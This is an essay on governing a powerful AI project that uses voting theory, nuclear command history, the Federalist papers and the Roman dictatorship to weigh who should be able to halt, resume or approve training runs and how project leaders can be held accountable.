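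More reviewers of the same kind would not help. A sixth reviewer with different methods, who flags 60 percent of dangerous runs both inside and outside the blind spot, would raise the share caught from 70 to 88 percent. False stops would also rise, from 41 to 47 percent, if this reviewer raised false alarms as often as each of the others. The sixth reviewer must be able to halt a run alone, because the other five would always outvote a warning about dangers they cannot see.

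### False stops when a rival is close

Whether one flag should be enough to stop a run depends on how common dangerous runs are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Sah and Stiglitz combine these in one number, β = (1 − α)*z*₂/(α*z*₁), where α is the share of good projects, *z*₁ the gain from a good one and *z*₂ the loss from a bad one. The larger β is, the more approvals a project should need. Majority rule is best when β is 1 and people are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one.

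Suppose one run in ten is dangerous, and each of five reviewers independently flags 60 percent of dangerous runs and 10 percent of safe ones. The probability that a run is dangerous and that a particular reviewer flags it while the other four clear it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴, or 0.0015. The corresponding probability for a safe run is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 0.059. A run with one flag therefore has only about a 2.5 percent chance of being dangerous. Halting it is worthwhile if letting a dangerous run continue does more than about 38 times as much harm as halting a safe one. With two flags, the threshold falls to about three times.

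If a dangerous run could cause a catastrophe, a factor of 38 is easy to exceed. But the harm from a false stop depends on how close the nearest rival is. Suppose a project does ten large runs a year, nine of them safe, and loses two weeks to each false stop. If one flag is enough to halt a run, the project loses about seven weeks a year, more than half of a three-month lead. Requiring two flags reduces the loss to a week and a half, and requiring a majority reduces it to about a day. An actor two years ahead could tolerate losing seven weeks a year, since its lead would last about fourteen years even if nothing restored it.

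A large lead therefore makes it easier to give many people the power to stop the work. A company a few weeks ahead may think it would risk its lead by letting any one of five people halt its work. A dominant actor has time for such halts, and it has no obvious need to save time by leaving the decision to one person. It might still face pressure to weaken the rule, because nearly four in five halts would be false alarms.

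### Vetoes as bargaining tools

Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone in the organization has the same aims, but people can also use vetoes for private ends. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues think that some of these vetoes presumably reflect national interests, while others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. Outsiders have trouble telling the two apart because governments usually defend a veto by appealing to the common good. Inside an AI project, a division head might flag every run until the division got more computers.

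If a single flag can halt a run, one of the five reviewers can stop all work by flagging everything. Under majority rule, that reviewer does little harm. The panel halts 5 percent of safe runs and, because one flag is always present, catches 82 percent of dangerous ones. Majority rule is much weaker against a leader who fills the panel with allies. If three of the five never flag anything, the panel can never reach a majority, but if one flag is enough, the two honest reviewers still catch 84 percent of dangerous runs. One compromise is to let a single flag halt a run for a few days and require a second to extend the halt. An obstructive reviewer could then cause only short delays, and an honest one would have time to persuade a second reviewer.

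It matters who chooses the reviewers, even if the leader is honest. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) finds that the quality of managers varies more over time when the authority to appoint them is more centralized. A project whose leader appoints every reviewer might have excellent safety reviews for some years and poor ones after a change of leader.

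### Persuasion, fear, delay and the agenda

All these calculations treat each person's judgment as fixed, but in practice reviewers talk to and persuade each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion usually improves individual judgment, though it can also spread misleading evidence. A reviewer who has found a real flaw may convince two others, which would help a panel that needs a majority. But a persuasive manager may talk the only worried reviewer out of raising a flag, which does the most damage where one flag would have been enough.

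The formulas also leave out fear and discouragement. Under majority rule, with one run in ten dangerous, colleagues would overrule about 64 percent of all flags. About one in nine of those overruled flags would concern a dangerous run, but the reviewer might not learn this until much later, and by then might have decided that flagging is pointless or bad for a career. If discouragement halved each reviewer's chance of flagging a dangerous run, from 0.6 to 0.3, the share of dangerous runs caught by majority rule would fall from 68 to 16 percent. Where one flag is enough, it would fall from 99 to 83 percent. Sah and Stiglitz suggest that a sense of powerlessness is hard to avoid in important decisions, because the more people must approve something, the less each of them counts. Individual power to stop avoids this problem, but a reviewer who has just delayed the project by two weeks for nothing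 may be afraid to use it again.

In Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, reviewers examine a project one after another and stop at the first rejection. In the example, this cuts the average number of reviews from five to 1.6 for a dangerous run and 4.1 for a safe one. But sequential review takes longer than simultaneous review, and competitors may use the time. A dangerous run can't start while the reviewers deliberate if they must consent to it first, but if all five must consent to a halt and each takes two days in turn, the run continues for ten days after the first warning.

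The outcome also depends on who decides what the others vote on. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, calls a veto player an *agenda setter* if it can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the example of the halted project, the chief executive and the board would both accept any pace below 80. If the chief executive makes the offer, training restarts at 40, and if the board makes it, at nearly 80. Once the head of safety has a veto, the range narrows to 20 and it matters less who makes the offer. For reviewers of training runs, the most important part of the agenda is the list of runs they see, because even a reviewer who can halt any run alone cannot halt one that nobody has reported.

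## Nuclear command: always usable when ordered, never usable otherwise

Voting rules settle which orders an organization gives, but they do not ensure that people carry out those orders or that nobody acts without one. Governments with nuclear weapons have worked on both problems for about eighty years. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the tension between them the *always/never dilemma*. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019) explains that leaders want weapons that always work when they order their use and are never used otherwise, and that most steps toward one goal make the other harder to reach. A general who can fire without asking can retaliate after enemy missiles have destroyed the capital, but can also start a war by mistake.

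*Positive control* covers whatever lets a leader's order reach the weapons and take effect, such as communication lines that survive an attack. *Negative control* covers whatever keeps everyone else from using the weapons, such as locks. The balance between them matters most when the leader is dead or out of contact. Narang (2019) describes two designs for that case in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications). Weapons that receive no order stay unusable under *assertive* command, while *delegative* command allows the troops who hold them to fire.

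### How sole authority arose

Only the US president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. This power, known as *sole authority*, began as a way to stop their use. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, writes that President Truman never gave a positive order to drop the atomic bombs on Japan, although he knew that the military would use at least one and favored the plan as he understood it. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman forbade any further atomic bombing without his explicit approval. A third bomb was about a week from being ready, and the work would otherwise have continued.

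Truman then kept the bombs away from the armed forces. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of them to a civilian commission, and in 1948 the National Security Council made it formal policy that the president had authority over their use. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) recounts that Truman did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use one. Nuclear weapons had no locks then, so anyone who held one could set it off.

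The reasons given for sole authority changed during the Cold War. Once a surprise missile attack could leave only minutes to respond, officials defended sole authority mainly because one person can decide quickly. Wellerstein adds that no statute specifies who may order nuclear use or how, and that the legal and constitutional arguments for a single decision-maker came later, to justify what presidents were already doing.

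### From the president to the missile

If satellites detect missiles heading for the United States, officers bring the president into an emergency conference with whichever advisers they can reach. Experts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase with prepared attack options and communications equipment. The president can ignore the advisers' views or order a strike without asking for them.

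Presidents prove their identity by reading a code from a card to a command center, usually the one in the Pentagon. This code does not unlock weapons. The command center sends the launch crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the attack plan, the launch time and the unlocking codes. The crews check the message against codes in their own safes. Authentication keeps an impostor from ordering a strike, but it also makes a genuine order more likely to fail. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a history of presidents' experience with sole authority, reports that Bill Clinton apparently lost the card for months and that Jimmy Carter's went to the dry cleaner's in a suit.

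The *two-person rule*, which the Kennedy administration introduced, requires at least two vetted people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. It guards against a lone saboteur or a disturbed officer, but it also lets one absent, injured or unwilling person hold up a valid order. The launch procedure for land-based missiles reduces this risk. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. A crew votes to launch when both its officers turn their keys together, and two votes are enough to launch. An authorized launch can therefore go ahead even if three crews refuse, while an unauthorized one would need at least four officers acting together, as well as the unlocking codes. If each crew independently had an even chance of refusing, an authorized launch would still go ahead 81 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if all five crews had to vote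 for it.

*Permissive action links* are coded switches that keep a weapon from working until somebody enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, citing the danger of an "individual psychotic" and of unauthorized use by American or allied troops. According to Narang, these locks can only delay someone who has the weapon and enough time. They also make it more likely that a weapon will stay locked when it is needed, because the attack that calls for retaliation may have destroyed the people who would send the code or the lines that would carry it. Some commanders resisted the locks because they feared the locks would make retaliation less credible. Submarine crews could launch without codes from outside until 1997.

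*Predelegation* is advance permission for commanders to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. It keeps an enemy from disarming the country by killing the president, but it raises the risk that a hasty or mistaken commander starts a nuclear war. In 1956 President Eisenhower allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. By 1959 certain commanders could use them against any major attack if they lacked the time or means to reach the president. Kennedy kept these instructions, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Until 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. President Johnson revised them after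 every adviser at a meeting urged him to.

Knight-Boyle finds that the last formal predelegation seems to have ended in 1992. The United States could give it up partly because it had built better warning and communication systems, which made an order from the president more likely to arrive in time. Engineering can therefore ease the always/never dilemma, but only for a country that can pay for it.

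### When field commanders gain control

Feaver and the political scientist Scott Sagan divided nuclear states into those with assertive and those with delegative command. Arceneaux objects that soldiers in the field must fire the weapons, so every state has to give them the ability to do so at some point. States differ in when they do it. Arceneaux therefore adds *conditional* command, in which political leaders keep tight control in peacetime and delegate control early in a crisis.

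| Type of command | When commanders gain the ability to fire | Main danger | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | Accident or unauthorized use at any time | United States in the Cold War |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | A crisis that turns nuclear by mistake | Russia, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis | An enemy strike that prevents retaliation | China |

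The American and Pakistani examples come from Narang, who is fairly tentative about Pakistan because governments reveal little about these systems. Arceneaux interviewed political and military leaders from India, Pakistan and South Africa, and argues that a regional power's choice depends on whether it faces an enemy with stronger conventional forces, how severe the domestic threats to its regime are, and how much autonomy its military has.

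*Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) argues that handing over control early in a crisis makes nuclear war more likely, even if neither side wants one. An enemy may mistake the preparations for signs of an attack. Military officers gain influence over decisions just as political leaders are trying to calm the crisis. The handover also happens when reliable information is scarce.

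Russia is Arceneaux's most worrying case. In peacetime it stores warheads apart from its ballistic missiles, and the president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff must act together to authorize their use. Early in a crisis, it would probably move warheads from its twelve central stores to bases and remove the coded locks. Merely approaching one of Russia's red lines could therefore raise the risk of nuclear use. Narang expects a similar shift in Pakistan, which relies on short-range Nasr missiles to deter the larger Indian army. These missiles must be usable near the front even if communications fail, and the troops in charge of them may have had little practice.

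No state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so this argument rests on how such a handover would work rather than on a record of disasters. It still seems persuasive, because the controls would disappear just when mistakes were most likely. China's assertive system avoids much of this danger, but it has to accept that a first strike might destroy its ability to retaliate.

### Many checks on subordinates, few on the president

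Codes, locks and paired officers can establish that an order comes from the president, but not that it is wise. Knight-Boyle judges the chance of a launch without a presidential order to be extremely low, but finds that only the judgment and courage of a few officers could stop an order that is illegal or based on a mistake.

American military personnel must refuse unlawful orders, but missile crews in underground bunkers would not know why the president had ordered a strike, and they are supposed to presume that orders reaching them are lawful. Only the senior officers at the command center and the head of US Strategic Command are likely to know enough to object. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexpected order should ask for more information rather than refuse. Kehler thinks such an order would very probably fail. Greg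 Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, is more worried about a president who behaves erratically during a war, when it is much easier to argue that a strike is lawful.

Officials have sometimes improvised checks on launch orders. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behavior, told military officers to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a launch order. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a similar instruction near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Neither man had the legal power to block an order. Wellerstein asks why anyone reassured by an informal veto would not make it formal. An informal veto leaves everyone uncertain in a crisis, and it gives the military the final decision, which Truman had wanted to prevent.

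Presidents have often been more cautious than the people around them. Eisenhower rejected nuclear strikes to help the French in Vietnam in 1954, and Kennedy chose a blockade of Cuba in 1962 although the Joint Chiefs unanimously recommended bombing. Kos and Gibbons suggest that bearing the responsibility alone may make a president more careful. That is plausible, but fear of retaliation would do the same, and the record covers only fourteen people. One of them, Nixon, later said he had considered using nuclear weapons four times.

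Despite their sole authority over launches, presidents had surprisingly little control over the war plans. When military leaders briefed Nixon, the most limited option used 1,750 nuclear weapons. Nixon formally called for smaller options in 1974, but the new war plan of 1976 did not include them. For years officers kept the details from the Pentagon civilians who were supposed to oversee the plan, saying they had "no need to know". Truly limited options became available only under President Reagan, after a team of civilian officials forced the issue. The planners had the power of an agenda setter, because a president with ten minutes to decide will mostly choose from the options at hand. The system therefore had unified command over launches but poor coherence in the years of planning beforehand, and resistance from below blocked a move toward restraint.

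### A second official or a slower response

Several proposals would require the president to get someone else's consent before launching a nuclear strike. Wellerstein describes one by three members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, under which the vice president and the speaker of the House would both have to agree to any nuclear strike. If the president could not reach them in a reasonable time, the president could decide alone. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the secretary of defense certify that an order is genuine and the attorney general certify that it is lawful, except when the country is under attack. A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war.

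Other proposals would give a president time to find out whether a warning of attack was real. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and the policy analyst Tom Collina propose taking land-based missiles off alert and giving up the option of launching them on warning, before an attack has landed.

Critics reply that such changes would slow the response to an attack and weaken deterrence. A brief from CSIS, a Washington research institute, notes the concern that limits on the president would add complexity and uncertainty, so that enemies and allies might doubt American promises to retaliate. An enemy might kill the second official, or the president and that official might disagree while missiles were in flight. Knight-Boyle adds that a defense secretary appointed by the president would be a weak check, and that giving an unelected official a veto raises constitutional problems. Weaver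 objects to taking missiles off alert because their guidance systems often fail to restart, and because rivals in a crisis would race to put their missiles back on alert.

The objection about speed is strong only when an attack is on its way. A president who decides to strike first has no such deadline, as Knight-Boyle acknowledges, so requiring joint consent for first strikes would have little downside. But a first strike is hard to define. Wellerstein imagines a small state that launches a single missile, which fails in mid-air, and asks whether the president could then retaliate without any check. Knight-Boyle concludes that nobody has yet designed an alternative with acceptable drawbacks, and that sole authority may be the best arrangement as long as nuclear weapons exist.

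### When the urgent order is to stop

An AI project in danger has an easier problem than a nuclear force. The always/never dilemma is hard because a single act, launching, has to be easy for the president and impossible for everyone else. In an AI project, the urgent act may be halting a run, which the project can make easy without making it easier to start or resume one.

The dilemma returns if proceeding is also urgent. Suppose hackers are attacking a dominant AI actor, and its best defense is a powerful model that nobody has finished testing. The leader would then have the same reasons as a president to want to act quickly and alone.

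Assertive command depends on weapons that do nothing until an order arrives. A training run normally continues until somebody halts it, but a project could require daily approval for each large run to continue, so that a breakdown in communication would stop the run.

AI work also involves far more decisions than nuclear command. A president may never give a launch order, while a large AI project starts new jobs all day. If two senior people had to approve every job, they would probably soon approve them without checking them. Narang sees complacency as a danger even for states with very reliable nuclear controls. Joint consent seems better suited to a few large steps, such as starting the biggest training runs, releasing a model or copying its weights.

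Locks are less useful for software than for bombs. A permissive action link is built into the weapon, and a stolen bomb is missing from the stockpile. Someone who copies model weights leaves the original in place, and the copy need not include any lock. Like a launched missile, weights that have left the project cannot be recalled, because an order to halt stops only the computers that the project controls.

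Despite all these differences, controls on subordinates do not restrain the leader of an AI company any more than they do in nuclear command. A company that tightens access to its models to keep out spies and rogue employees may leave its chief executive as free as before, or freer, since fewer colleagues could interfere. Requiring a second person's consent would be easier for a training run than for a nuclear launch, because no training run has to start within ten minutes. The need for speed, which is the main modern argument for sole authority, is therefore a weak reason to let one leader alone approve training runs.

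Arceneaux's warning about early delegation also applies to AI projects. A project might keep strict rules in quiet times and suspend them when a rival came close. Its staff would then face the fewest checks when they were under the most pressure, and the rival might take the change as the start of a sprint and speed up too. To guard against this, the project could decide in advance which emergency powers its leader will have and make them mainly powers to stop.

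The history of the war plans suggests that a leader who wants a partial pause will need a plan prepared in advance. If the engineers have prepared only for full speed and a complete shutdown, a worried leader may put off the shutdown for too long. Practice also helps. In 1977 Carter became the first president to take part in a nuclear war game, and he seems to have changed the procedures as a result, cutting the number of people on the emergency call and asking for the attack options on a single sheet of paper. Carter could only simulate a launch, but the managers of an AI project could order a real halt for an hour and see which machines kept running.

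## Unity in the executive and the separation of powers

In 1788, Alexander Hamilton argued for putting one person in charge of the executive branch, in one of the essays that he, James Madison and John Jay wrote to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the proposed US Constitution. Some people thought a strong executive had no place in a republic, and many wanted the president to need the consent of a council. Hamilton's reply is a classic defense of unified command, but it defends unity only within the executive branch, not across the whole government.

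### Hamilton on energy and blame

Hamilton (1788) argues in *The Federalist 70* that a government that executes its laws feebly is a bad government, whatever its merits in theory. A good executive therefore needs energy, which comes from unity, duration, adequate support and sufficient powers. To be safe for a republic, it must also depend on the people and be responsible for its conduct. Hamilton believes a single president can be both energetic and safe.

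Unity helps because one person usually acts more decisively, energetically, secretly and quickly than a group. A state can lose it by appointing two equal rulers, like the consuls of Rome, or by requiring one ruler to get a council's consent. In either case, colleagues will quarrel. People often oppose a plan because they had no part in making it, or because they dislike whoever did. Those who advised against a plan may even feel honor-bound to see it fail. Inside an executive, such opposition can obstruct a measure from the first step to the last, which is especially dangerous in war.

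Hamilton takes the opposite view of the legislature, where quick decisions do harm more often than good. Disagreement there sometimes blocks a useful law, but it also promotes careful thought and restrains the majority. It ends once a law passes, because everyone must then obey it. Hamilton thus wants many people to make the rules and one person to carry them out. This division is imperfect, since a president at war must decide many things that no law has settled.

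His other main objection is that a plural executive hides faults. A governor can claim the council overruled him, and the council can claim it was too divided to do better. In New York, where the governor shared the power of appointment with a council, each side blamed the other for some scandalous appointments, and the public could not tell who was responsible.

Hamilton also argues that a small council can be more dangerous than a single ruler whom everybody watches, because a cunning leader can unite its six or twelve members and combine their influence. By this reasoning, five executives who have run an AI project together for years may be a greater threat than one. The argument is weaker for a panel that can only halt training runs, because its members would gain little power by conspiring.

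### Madison on dividing power

Hamilton's single president was to be part of a divided government. In *The Federalist 47*, Madison (1788) calls the accumulation of all legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands the very definition of tyranny, even if elected officials hold it. But he accepts some overlap between the branches, as in Britain, where the king could veto laws and appoint judges but could not make a law alone or try cases. Madison sees a danger to liberty when whoever holds the whole of one power also holds the whole of another.

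An AI project has rough equivalents of the legislative, executive and judicial powers. Somebody writes the rules about which training runs are too dangerous, somebody conducts the runs, and somebody decides whether a particular run meets the rules. A chief executive who controls all three fits Madison's definition of tyranny on a small scale. The definition doesn't fit a chief executive who conducts the runs and can veto a new safety rule, but cannot write the rules alone or decide whether a particular run meets them.

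Dividing these powers on paper is not enough. Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 48*, dismisses purely written limits as "parchment barriers". Virginia's constitution required separate departments, yet its legislature regularly decided matters that belonged to the courts. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, said this happened because judges and executive officials depended on the legislature for their pay and, in some cases, their jobs. A safety team that gets its salaries and computers from the division it reviews has the same weakness. Madison feared legislatures most because they controlled the money, but in an AI company the chief executive is more likely to control it.

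Madison also supports Hamilton on one point. Pennsylvania's executive had so many members that none felt individually responsible, and Madison thought this made them more willing to exceed their powers.

Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, proposes giving the members of each branch of government both the means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. He writes that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," because officials who value their positions will defend the powers that go with them. He wants the members of each branch to have as little say as possible over the appointment and pay of those in the others, but makes an exception for judges, whose permanent tenure soon frees them from any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

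A safety reviewer with a fixed term could be fairly independent of the leader who appointed them. Finding real flaws should also help the reviewer's career. Paying reviewers in shares that gain value with every release would instead give them a reason to overlook flaws, and if the whole staff held such shares, ambition would lead everyone to favor release.

Madison was wary of giving an official an absolute veto because the official might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might treacherously abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested that a weak department should have allies inside a stronger one. For a nervous reviewer, the equivalent might be a few board members willing to defend an unpopular halt.

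### Discretion in an emergency

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) defines *prerogative* as the power to act for the public good without the direction of the law, and sometimes against it. Rulers need this power because lawmakers cannot foresee everything, are not always in session, and are usually too numerous to act quickly. In Locke's example, it may be right to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading.

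An AI leader who breached contracts with thousands of customers by immediately shutting down a dangerous system could give a similar defense. So could one who broke a safety rule to use an untested model against hackers. Locke's prerogative covers both cases, but emergency powers limited to shutting systems down would cover only the first.

Locke repeats a saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty. People let a good ruler bend the law, and a bad successor then claims the same freedom as a right. If a trusted chief executive skips safety reviews in emergencies, a successor will find it easier to skip them when there is no emergency.

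Someone also has to judge whether a ruler has used prerogative well. Locke expected the people to see easily whether an action helped or harmed them. But if the legislature meets only when the executive summons it, as in the England of his time, he says there is "no judge on earth" between the two, and the people can only appeal to heaven, which in practice meant resistance. A board that meets only when the chief executive calls it would be in a similar position. Fixed meeting dates and a right for any two members to call a meeting would be an easy remedy.

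### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic's emergency procedure left less to the ruler's own judgment. Two consuls normally governed for a year, and each could block the other. In a crisis, the Senate could ask a consul to name a dictator for a stated task, such as fighting a war. The dictator outranked the consuls but was expected to resign when the task was done, and could serve at most six months. The people who declared the emergency therefore did not gain power from it.

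Fulcrum's *Timeline of the Roman Dictatorship*, a companion to Mark Wilson's history *Dictator* (2021), counts at least 85 uses of the office over three centuries. Some were for religious rites, so the number overstates how often Romans handed over command in an emergency. Even so, many men held the office and gave it up. Fulcrum describes their power as total and unanswerable, so the time limit had to provide the restraint that Hamilton expected from blame.

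In 217 BC, after Hannibal had destroyed a Roman army, the dictator Quintus Fabius Maximus used his sole command to avoid another major battle and wear the invaders down instead. Romans impatient with this strategy gave his deputy, Minucius, equal command. Minucius took half the army, attacked, and escaped disaster only because Fabius rescued him. Sole command had let Fabius hold the whole army back, and dividing the command let the impatient Minucius attack. But the restraint depended on Fabius, whose term soon ended. The following year, new consuls fought Hannibal at Cannae and lost most of their army.

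Sulla broke with this design in 82 BC. He had just won a civil war and his soldiers controlled Rome, so those who formally appointed him dictator could hardly refuse. His task was to write laws and restore the republic, which could mean almost anything, and his term had no end date. He eventually resigned, but by his own choice. Julius Caesar was first dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, mainly to conduct elections. He became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in early 44 BC, shortly before a group of senators killed him.

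Rome's old limits worked while soldiers would obey the next commander, but failed once armies depended on their own generals for land and money. An AI project that borrowed the Roman design would therefore need a crisis manager who did not already control the computers and model weights. The manager's access could expire automatically on a fixed date, as long as only someone else could renew it.

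### Whether law or politics restrains a leader

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, doubt that legal limits restrain modern executives much, even in calmer times. In *The Credible Executive* (2007), they argue that Congress often lacks the information to monitor national security policy. If officials say that discussing a secret program would ruin it, legislators have no real way to check the claim. Monitoring also takes effort but benefits everyone, so each legislator is tempted to leave it to the others. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they conclude that a strong presidency is inevitable. They argue that politics restrains presidents more than law does, because presidents need votes, popularity and public trust.

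Trust is hard to win because a bad leader can make the same promises as a good one. Posner and Vermeule advise a well-meaning leader to signal good intentions by giving up some control in a way that would hurt a bad leader more. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, put two prominent Republicans in charge of the War and Navy Departments, where they could have raised the alarm if his war strategy had strayed too far from the public interest.

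A leader who announced an AI pause would face similar distrust. Rivals might suspect secret training, and the public might suspect that a few insiders were still using the best model. Giving known critics access to the computing records and a veto over restarting would make the pause more believable. These checks could ruin a dishonest leader's plans, while an honest leader would lose only some freedom. A well-meaning leader would therefore benefit from accepting some internal checks.

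Critics reply that Posner and Vermeule underrate the law. Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, recalls that during the 2008 financial crisis, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee to ask House Speaker Nancy Pelosi for legislation. The executive had the expertise and faced an emergency, but the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of its legal authority. Congress later refused to fund transfers from the prison at Guantánamo Bay, which stopped President Obama from emptying it. Huq concludes that law and politics work together, and that neither can replace the other.

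Posner and Vermeule point out that court orders account for less than 4 percent of releases from Guantánamo. Mortenson (2014), in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, answers that after a Supreme Court decision in 2008, detainees won more than half of their challenges to detention, and more than 80 percent of the winners had since gone free. The government also released many others before any court ruled, plausibly because it expected to lose. Both sets of figures can be correct, because a count of court orders leaves out releases that officials made to avoid one.

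Mortenson also cites Jack Goldsmith, who led the Justice Department office that advises the executive on the law. Goldsmith badly wanted to find a legal basis for an important counterterrorism program, but spent months trying without success. The Claremont Review of Books' *A review of The Executive Unbound* adds that vague statutes can strengthen judges, who can decide how closely to examine the government's actions.

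The critics seem right that law restrains presidents more than Posner and Vermeule allow, although much of the critics' evidence concerns disputes that had already become public. For AI, the more serious problem is that Posner and Vermeule rely on politics to restrain presidents where law cannot. The head of a company faces no voters and, if the company is dominant, may have little fear of losing customers. If legal limits are as weak as Posner and Vermeule believe, such a leader would face few legal or political restraints.

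### Four jobs in a pause

Declaring a pause, carrying it out, ending it and judging it afterwards are separate jobs, and the arguments for unity do not apply equally to all four. Hamilton objected to making the executive wait for other people's consent, but nobody has to wait if any one of several people can declare a pause alone. He might still have objected that this power would obstruct a leader's good plans.

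His argument is strongest once someone has declared the halt. One manager should then have authority to stop every team and machine, so that a division head who disagrees cannot keep a run going while colleagues argue.

Extending or ending a pause is more like making a law. There are usually days or weeks to decide, and disagreement may bring out evidence that the leader has missed, so a group should make this decision. As the case of Fabius suggests, the manager's special powers should expire on a fixed date, but the pause should not expire with them. The group could vote at set intervals so that a pause doesn't continue merely because nobody has reviewed it. It should record each member's vote and reasons, or its members could blame one another as New York's officials did.

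Neither the manager nor this group should make the final judgment on whether they acted well, since each may have errors to hide. Madison's principle calls for a reviewer they cannot dismiss. That reviewer also needs records they cannot alter and the right to begin an inquiry without their permission. Outside auditors or courts could do part of this work.

### Blame when the work is secret

Hamilton counted secrecy among the benefits of unity, yet he relied on public watchfulness to keep a single executive honest. These two positions conflict in a project that hides most of its work. Unity helps outsiders identify who was responsible for a failure, but they must first learn that the failure happened, and unity doesn't help with that.

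An example with invented numbers shows how secrecy can make a single leader harder to hold responsible than a committee. Suppose that once a serious error is public, outsiders identify the right person 90 percent of the time under a single leader and 50 percent of the time under a committee. In an open project, where every error becomes public, the single leader is easier to hold responsible. In a secret project, suppose an error has a 20 percent chance of exposure under a leader with a few loyal aides and a 60 percent chance under a committee, which has more people who might talk. Outsiders then identify the right person 18 percent of the time under the leader and 30 percent under the committee. If the committee's members cover for each other, as Hamilton feared, and the chance of exposure falls below 36 percent, the single leader is again easier to hold responsible.

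After investigations in the 1970s exposed abuses by American intelligence agencies, new laws required the president to approve every covert action personally and the executive to report such actions to Congress. Mortenson, drawing on Goldsmith, describes these requirements as part of a bargain that also brought many more lawyers into intelligence work. The approval requirement makes one person responsible for each covert action, much as Hamilton would have wanted.

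Having a single chief executive did not settle the blame in the Iran–Contra affair of the 1980s, when officials under President Reagan secretly sold weapons to Iran, hoping to free American hostages, and used some of the money to arm rebels in Nicaragua. Reagan denied knowing of the arms-for-hostages scheme, a denial that Posner and Vermeule list as probably deceptive. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, told Congress that he had torn up a signed approval because it would have embarrassed the president. A rule required the president's signature, but people loyal to him held the evidence.

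A secret AI project could have one named person sign for every large training run, release and restart, and immediately send a copy to someone the signer cannot dismiss. The copy should include the warnings the signer had received, since a signature alone does not show whether a bad decision was reckless or an honest mistake.

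## Restraint ordered from the top

Hamilton wanted one person in charge so that the executive could act decisively, but a leader can use that power to push dangerous work forward as easily as to stop it. Past leaders who faced this choice offer some evidence on whether central authority favors restraint or just makes it easier for leaders to do what they already want.

### Two weapons programs that leaders ended

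In early 1969 the American stock of biological weapons was becoming an embarrassment. An Army nerve gas test had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah the year before, and members of Congress were attacking the chemical and biological program. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April, and Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one in May. Officials from several departments worked on it until November.

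They considered biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which made biological weapons look much less useful. Germs took days to work and might spread unpredictably, and nuclear weapons already deterred attacks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to keep an offensive program, but Laird, the State Department and White House science advisers favored ending it. On November 25, about seven months after Laird's request, Nixon renounced biological weapons entirely, even for retaliation.

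The decision held, with one known lapse. In February 1970 Nixon extended it to toxins, which are poisons made by living things, and the Army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. But in 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which one employee had kept despite the president's clear order.

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by the time F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. De Klerk himself proposed ending the program, asked a small group of officials to plan how, and gave the order in February 1990. Few people knew of the weapons, and nobody who might have objected had the power to stop him. Technicians dismantled the bombs by about mid-1991 while an outside auditor watched, and South Africa then joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. De Klerk didn't tell the public about the weapons until March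 1993. International inspectors found no sign that any remained, and South Africa has not built one since.

This was easier because the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and disarmament would help South Africa escape its isolation. Some critics suspect that the white government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government elected by the black majority. De Klerk's predecessors had used much the same secretive chain of command to build the bombs, so the restraint came from a new leader in a new situation rather than from how the program was organized.

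### When the leader wants to go ahead

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then built the largest biological weapons program known. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biologist, urged the leadership to apply the new genetic techniques to weapons. Leonid Brezhnev's government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, within about two years of the signing. There is little sign that anyone with power objected, and the diplomats who had negotiated the treaty seem not to have known about the program.

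In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet biological weapons program stayed hidden until a defector described it to the British in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

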